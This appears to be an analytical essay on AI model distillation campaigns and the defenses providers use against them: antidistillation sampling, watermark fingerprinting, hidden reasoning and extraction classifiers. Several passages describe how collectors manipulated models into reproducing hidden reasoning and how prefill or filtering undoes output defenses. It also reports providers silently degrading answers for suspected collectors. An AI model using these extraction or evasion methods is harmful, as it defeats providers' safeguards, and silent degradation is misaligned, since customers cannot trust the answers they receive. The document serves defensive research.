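Early attempts to imitate a leading model were disappointing. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found these models competitive with ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the models copied ChatGPT's style but closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The largest dataset was about a thousandth the size of Lambert's lower estimate for the 2026 campaigns, and it predated the long reasoning traces that later made better training data.

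Distillation works better now. In the tests by Diao and colleagues, training on ordinary answers from an undefended teacher model raised one student model's score in school mathematics by 49.5 points, although some of that gain may come from learning the answer format. The current dispute is about how much of a leading competitor's progress comes from distillation.

Lambert thinks it is not a crucial factor. In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that developers mainly use a teacher's text near the start of the later training stages, to start a student on a type of reasoning. Such datasets have contained on the order of a million prompts. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and put the student through extensive reinforcement learning. As the reinforcement learning stage has grown, the teacher's text has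 accounted for less of the final performance.

Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, because the teacher's attempts contain different mistakes, and successes the student might never reach. Generating attempts also takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, so a competitor can't avoid that computation by buying text.

Beren Millidge goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), accepting that a teacher's text is an efficient way to start but arguing that Chinese companies could manage without it. DeepSeek's original R1 paper described a model that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, without initial reasoning traces, though this was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly. A developer can also have a student make many attempts and train on the best ones.

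US security agencies hold the opposite view. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Anthropic reports that distillation greatly improved student models in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks in its own research, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected text contains little about either subject. That would be strong evidence that gains from many useful answers add up to a general skill, but Anthropic gives no figures. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from copying its models, while Lambert and Millidge work for organizations that train on other models' outputs.

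The argument from reinforcement learning is also weaker than it looks. Millidge writes that the difficulty is usually in building varied practice problems and checking the answers reliably, and Lambert writes that good prompts are often the hardest thing to get. A teacher can supply both the problems and the checks. Anthropic reports that collectors have used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and its September report describes Xiaomi using Claude to reconstruct the software environments developers had been working in. Lambert doubts that grading by a teacher helps much during reinforcement learning, and considers the strongest models too expensive for it. But once a teacher has written a task, the student can attempt it many times.

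None of this counts against version 2. Lambert expects distillation to be very useful when a developer enters a subject where it is far behind, and he writes in *The distillation panic* that distillation is standard practice in the industry, including for the Olmo models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, Musk answered "Partly." The dispute matters more for version 4 (full copy), because a student that still needs extensive reinforcement learning has not reached the teacher's level by imitation. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that training on a teacher's text sometimes makes a student unexpectedly worse.

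It may be impossible to say how much one teacher model contributed to a finished model. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model's outputs to train a small program that converts documents into clean text, then uses that program to prepare data for a new model. Part of the new model's ability comes from GPT's outputs, even though it may never have trained on a sentence that GPT wrote.

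## What follows for defenses that act on outputs

A defense can be worth having even if it doesn't make distillation impossible. A provider benefits if a competitor's student model gains less, costs more to train or is released six months later, and a competitor that fears detection may not try. How much of this a provider can achieve depends on which version of the claim is true.

### What each version leaves possible

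| If this version is true | What the provider could still achieve |
|---|---|
| 1. Something to learn | Prevention, since what a learner picks up from an answer need not help a student with other questions |
| 2. Some gain | A smaller gain for the student, a higher price and delay, by altering or withholding text |
| 3. Equal gain | A higher price and delay, but only by selling less text or refusing some customers |
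| 4. Full copy | Delay, until the competitor has collected enough text |

Altering text helps prevent distillation only in the first two rows. A provider can detect distillation in all four, because it can mark text without making it less instructive.

Zhipu's campaign collected 3.4 million exchanges from Claude in 17 days. If a defense had made each exchange a tenth as useful for training, and Zhipu could not have opened more accounts, it would have needed 170 days to get the same training value. By then Anthropic might have released a newer model. Competitors seem to want the latest model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. But a competitor that can open ten times as many accounts avoids the delay, though it pays more.

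OpenAI's stated aims are limited in this way. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the company wants collectors to get less material, pay more for it and move more slowly.

### How to judge a defense

For a defense that alters text, a natural starting point is what the provider gets in return for making its own product worse:

ratio = points of student accuracy removed / points of teacher accuracy lost

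If a defense lowers the student's score by 10 points and the teacher's by 2, the ratio of student loss to teacher loss is 5. The ratio is undefined when the teacher loses nothing, and it doesn't show how much the student still gains over its undistilled baseline, so researchers need to report that gain too. A provider also needs to know how much computation the defense adds, how much harder the text becomes to read, and what kind of student the researchers assumed.

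How well antidistillation sampling works depends heavily on what the student's trainer does. According to Libon and colleagues, a passive student loses about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20%, a ratio of 2. If the trainer deletes repeated passages and asks the teacher again about as often as an honest customer would have to, the student recovers almost completely and the ratio falls close to zero. The defense also made the teacher about three times as slow in tests by Allouah and colleagues, and the language model Ma and colleagues used as a rater scored its traces much lower than ordinary ones. A provider using it would give every customer slower and worse text for protection that a moderately careful competitor can undo.

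Libon and colleagues suggest basing the assumed competitor on what a real one could afford, compared with its next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. That doesn't depend on the size of a test set. They also want defenders to report results for several kinds of competitor and to repeat the tests whenever the provider's interface changes, because interface options can weaken a defense. For example, some interfaces let customers write the opening words of the model's answer, an option called prefill. In one of their experiments, starting every answer with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 points, because the defense had less effect once the answer had a sensible beginning. DeepSeek offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

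The ratio looks much better if only suspected collectors get the altered text. If a provider wrongly suspects a share f of its honest customers, their average loss is

f × points of teacher accuracy lost

If f is 0.1% and the loss is 20 points, honest customers lose 0.02 points on average, although the few whom the provider suspects lose all 20. The hard part is then finding the collectors. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense, for example, has little effect unless the provider alters more than half of a student's training answers. A provider that can recognize more than half of a competitor's requests could also refuse them.

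### Protecting the hidden reasoning

The defenses that Anthropic and OpenAI described in the autumn of 2026 mainly protect text that customers were never meant to see. Both companies show summaries in place of the full reasoning, but collectors had found ways to make the models repeat the original. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such operation, which began in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced its hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or reaching stored conversations.

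The journalist 许 describes Anthropic's response in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. API accounts created after August 31 can't edit the history of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Editing is a risk because a model's earlier reasoning can remain attached to the conversation, and a collector might change the surrounding messages and ask for that reasoning again under another pretext. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for that request.

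Similarly, if anyone changes an earlier message, OpenAI's software drops the reasoning that came after it, O'Shei writes. OpenAI also checks the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, because the model could copy its reasoning into them.

Anthropic added a two-stage classifier to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate uses, which is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. Extraction attempts may be even rarer, so most of the requests it blocks could be legitimate. For example, if the figure applies to single requests and 100 requests in a million are extraction attempts, the classifier could block up to 1,000 legitimate requests along with those 100.

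These measures limit what every user can see, but others depend on who is asking. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting, and sets lower usage limits for accounts that keep trying. In February it had already tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because collectors often used those routes to set up false accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, often removing a whole network at once.

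These defenses also burden honest developers. Some have to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so a developer whose request is blocked by mistake still pays for it. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which 许 reports it described as a meaningful loss of revenue.

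Extraction has become much harder. Deccan Chronicle reports a figure of 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI's internal tests used six AI models as attackers, according to 新智元. In those tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a collector would need an average of 500 to get one trace, up from about two. Real collectors can invent attacks that the six models didn't try, but they may also have to pay for each failure.

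These figures measure how much text was extracted, not what a student model learns from it. Anthropic measured learning in a separate experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so hiding the reasoning lowered the student's score by 8.6 points. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

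### Altering text for suspected collectors

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts and networks, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. The agencies also recommend that companies share what they find with other providers and with cloud companies, because collectors switch automatically to another route when one provider blocks them. Finally, they recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected collectors so that large campaigns benefit less.

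The last of these is an output-level defense, and the same advisory contains a reason to doubt it. The agencies report that Chinese companies have sophisticated methods of checking the quality of collected text for signs of countermeasures. A collector that notices an alteration can discard the text, clean it or move to another account. Subtlety matters because a collector that doesn't notice the alteration may train on the text and be worse off.

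But a subtle alteration is also hard for an honest customer to notice, and a customer who doesn't notice it may rely on the worse answer instead of complaining or going elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that users of Claude Fable 5 would be able to see when it intervened against distillation, but not when it limited the model's help with some kinds of AI development. The hidden methods included steering vectors, the technique in Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions.

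Some alterations were already in use before the advisory. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in March. Libon and colleagues recount that it contained a function that adds descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. The purpose was presumably to spoil recorded sessions as training data, since a student model might learn to call tools that don't exist. Customers who use the model for programming don't need these descriptions.

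Providers mostly act, though, as if version 3 were true of the text they deliver. They withhold the reasoning, decide who may buy the rest, and leave the final answer unchanged. Anthropic announced work on less instructive outputs in February, but the measures it described in October are mostly restrictions on access. This behavior is only weak evidence for version 3, since a company might choose access controls because they are cheaper, and one that had found a good way to alter text would have reasons not to publish it.

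### Leaving a mark in the student

A provider that fingerprints its outputs assumes that a student model will learn from them and tries to make it learn a recognizable trait. The provider can later test a competitor's model for that trait.

An older method, the red-and-green-list watermark, works as follows:

1. Before each token, the software feeds the two preceding tokens and a secret key into a function that marks half of the vocabulary as green.
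2. It raises the score of every green token by the same amount, so the teacher uses green tokens more than half of the time.
3. A student trained on the text picks up a weaker form of the same preference.
4. The provider gives the student many pieces of text and measures how likely it is to continue with a green token.

The preference is invisible without the key, because the green list changes with every pair of preceding tokens. A model that has never trained on the marked text should choose green tokens half of the time. If the average over n pieces of text is g, and g is above 0.5, the probability that such a model would score this high by chance is at most

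p = exp( −2n · (g − 0.5)² )

An average of 0.52 gives a p-value of 0.45 over 1,000 pieces of text, which is inconclusive, but 0.0003 over 10,000. Even a small preference for green tokens is therefore detectable if the provider can test the student often. The provider doesn't need the student's weights, since it can count green tokens in the student's ordinary replies, but it then needs more replies.

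The older method favors all green tokens equally, including those that make no sense in the sentence. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) replaces this uniform bonus with a formula adapted from antidistillation sampling, which estimates how training on a token would change a proxy student's loss on protected problems. The adapted formula instead estimates the change in the proxy's probability of choosing a green token, so the software prefers tokens that would make a student favor green ones.

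Computing this exactly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training can raise one token's score without changing the others, and that all scores are equally easy to change. This is exactly true if only the last layer of the proxy is trainable. The bonus for token w then becomes

Δ(w) = q(w) · (1 − L) if w is green

Δ(w) = −q(w) · L if w is not green

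where q(w) is the proxy's probability for w, and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "therefore" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, and the last two are green. L is 0.4, so "therefore" gets a bonus of 0.18, "hence" gets 0.06, and "so" gets a penalty of 0.24. A green word that would be absurd at this point has a probability near zero and gets almost no bonus. The software needs one extra run of the proxy per token, where antidistillation sampling needs two.

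Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, conversation and programming, with a teacher of seven billion weights and students of three billion. In mathematics, at the same teacher accuracy, the average p was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with the older watermark. Many researchers would accept only the first as evidence that the student had trained on the teacher's text. Even 0.01 is rather weak evidence for accusing a company, since a provider that tested 100 models that had not trained on its text might expect up to one false alarm.

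A real student would train on a mixture of texts, so the researchers also mixed the marked answers with ordinary ones. The mark weakened as the share of marked answers fell. The new method still beat the older one at most shares, but for this test they had set it so strong that the teacher answered only 52% of the problems correctly. They imagine a provider using such a setting only for requests it already suspects. The tests also used the same prompts as the student's training data. A provider has records of its customers' requests, but it would have to guess which ones were used to train a competitor's model.

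The mark hardly affected what students learned when student and proxy were the same model. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a competitor that sees normal results has no reason to suspect a mark. It also means the method doesn't reduce the competitor's gain. A competitor could probably weaken the mark by having another model reword the text, since the green list for each token depends on the exact tokens before it.

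It is unclear what a provider could do with a positive test. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law. Breaking the terms of service is a weak basis for an accusation of theft. Using false identities or otherwise getting around access limits is more serious and could support a civil or criminal case. A fingerprint can suggest that a model trained on the teacher's text, but it can't show who bought the text or whether they lied about who they were. For that, a provider needs the account records it already uses to ban collectors.

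### Whether altering text is worth pursuing

Researchers have a good reason to keep working on altering outputs, because the main alternative is to hide the reasoning. Xu and colleagues, several of whom also developed antidistillation sampling, object in their slides that models now solve problems and even make decisions for people, but those people can't see the reasoning. A provider that trusted an alteration to protect its reasoning traces could show them to users again.

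How much of a trace's usefulness customers would regain depends on the alteration. A trace without the model's doubts, or one rewritten in dense technical language, would be less useful to someone supervising the model. Shared seeds avoid this problem but protect only against collectors who use many accounts. An altered trace may also give a false picture of how the model reached its answer, and some customers would be better off with an honest summary.

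Libon and colleagues warn that a weak defense can be worse than none, because companies may rely on it to protect their property or show that they comply with regulations, and stop looking for something better. They point to earlier work on adversarial images and jailbreaks, where defenses passed their first tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. A provider that used antidistillation sampling but allowed prefill would think it was protected while a competitor recovered nearly everything.

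This is an argument against trusting a defense too much, and a provider could respond by testing against adaptive students and treating altered text as one obstacle among several. If the alteration doesn't harm honest customers, even a modest effect on competitors is useful. The warning matters more when a provider's decision depends on the defense. A company might sell access to a model with dangerous hacking skills because it believes that nobody can copy those skills from the altered text. If it is wrong, it may find out only when a competitor releases a model with the same skills and none of the safeguards.
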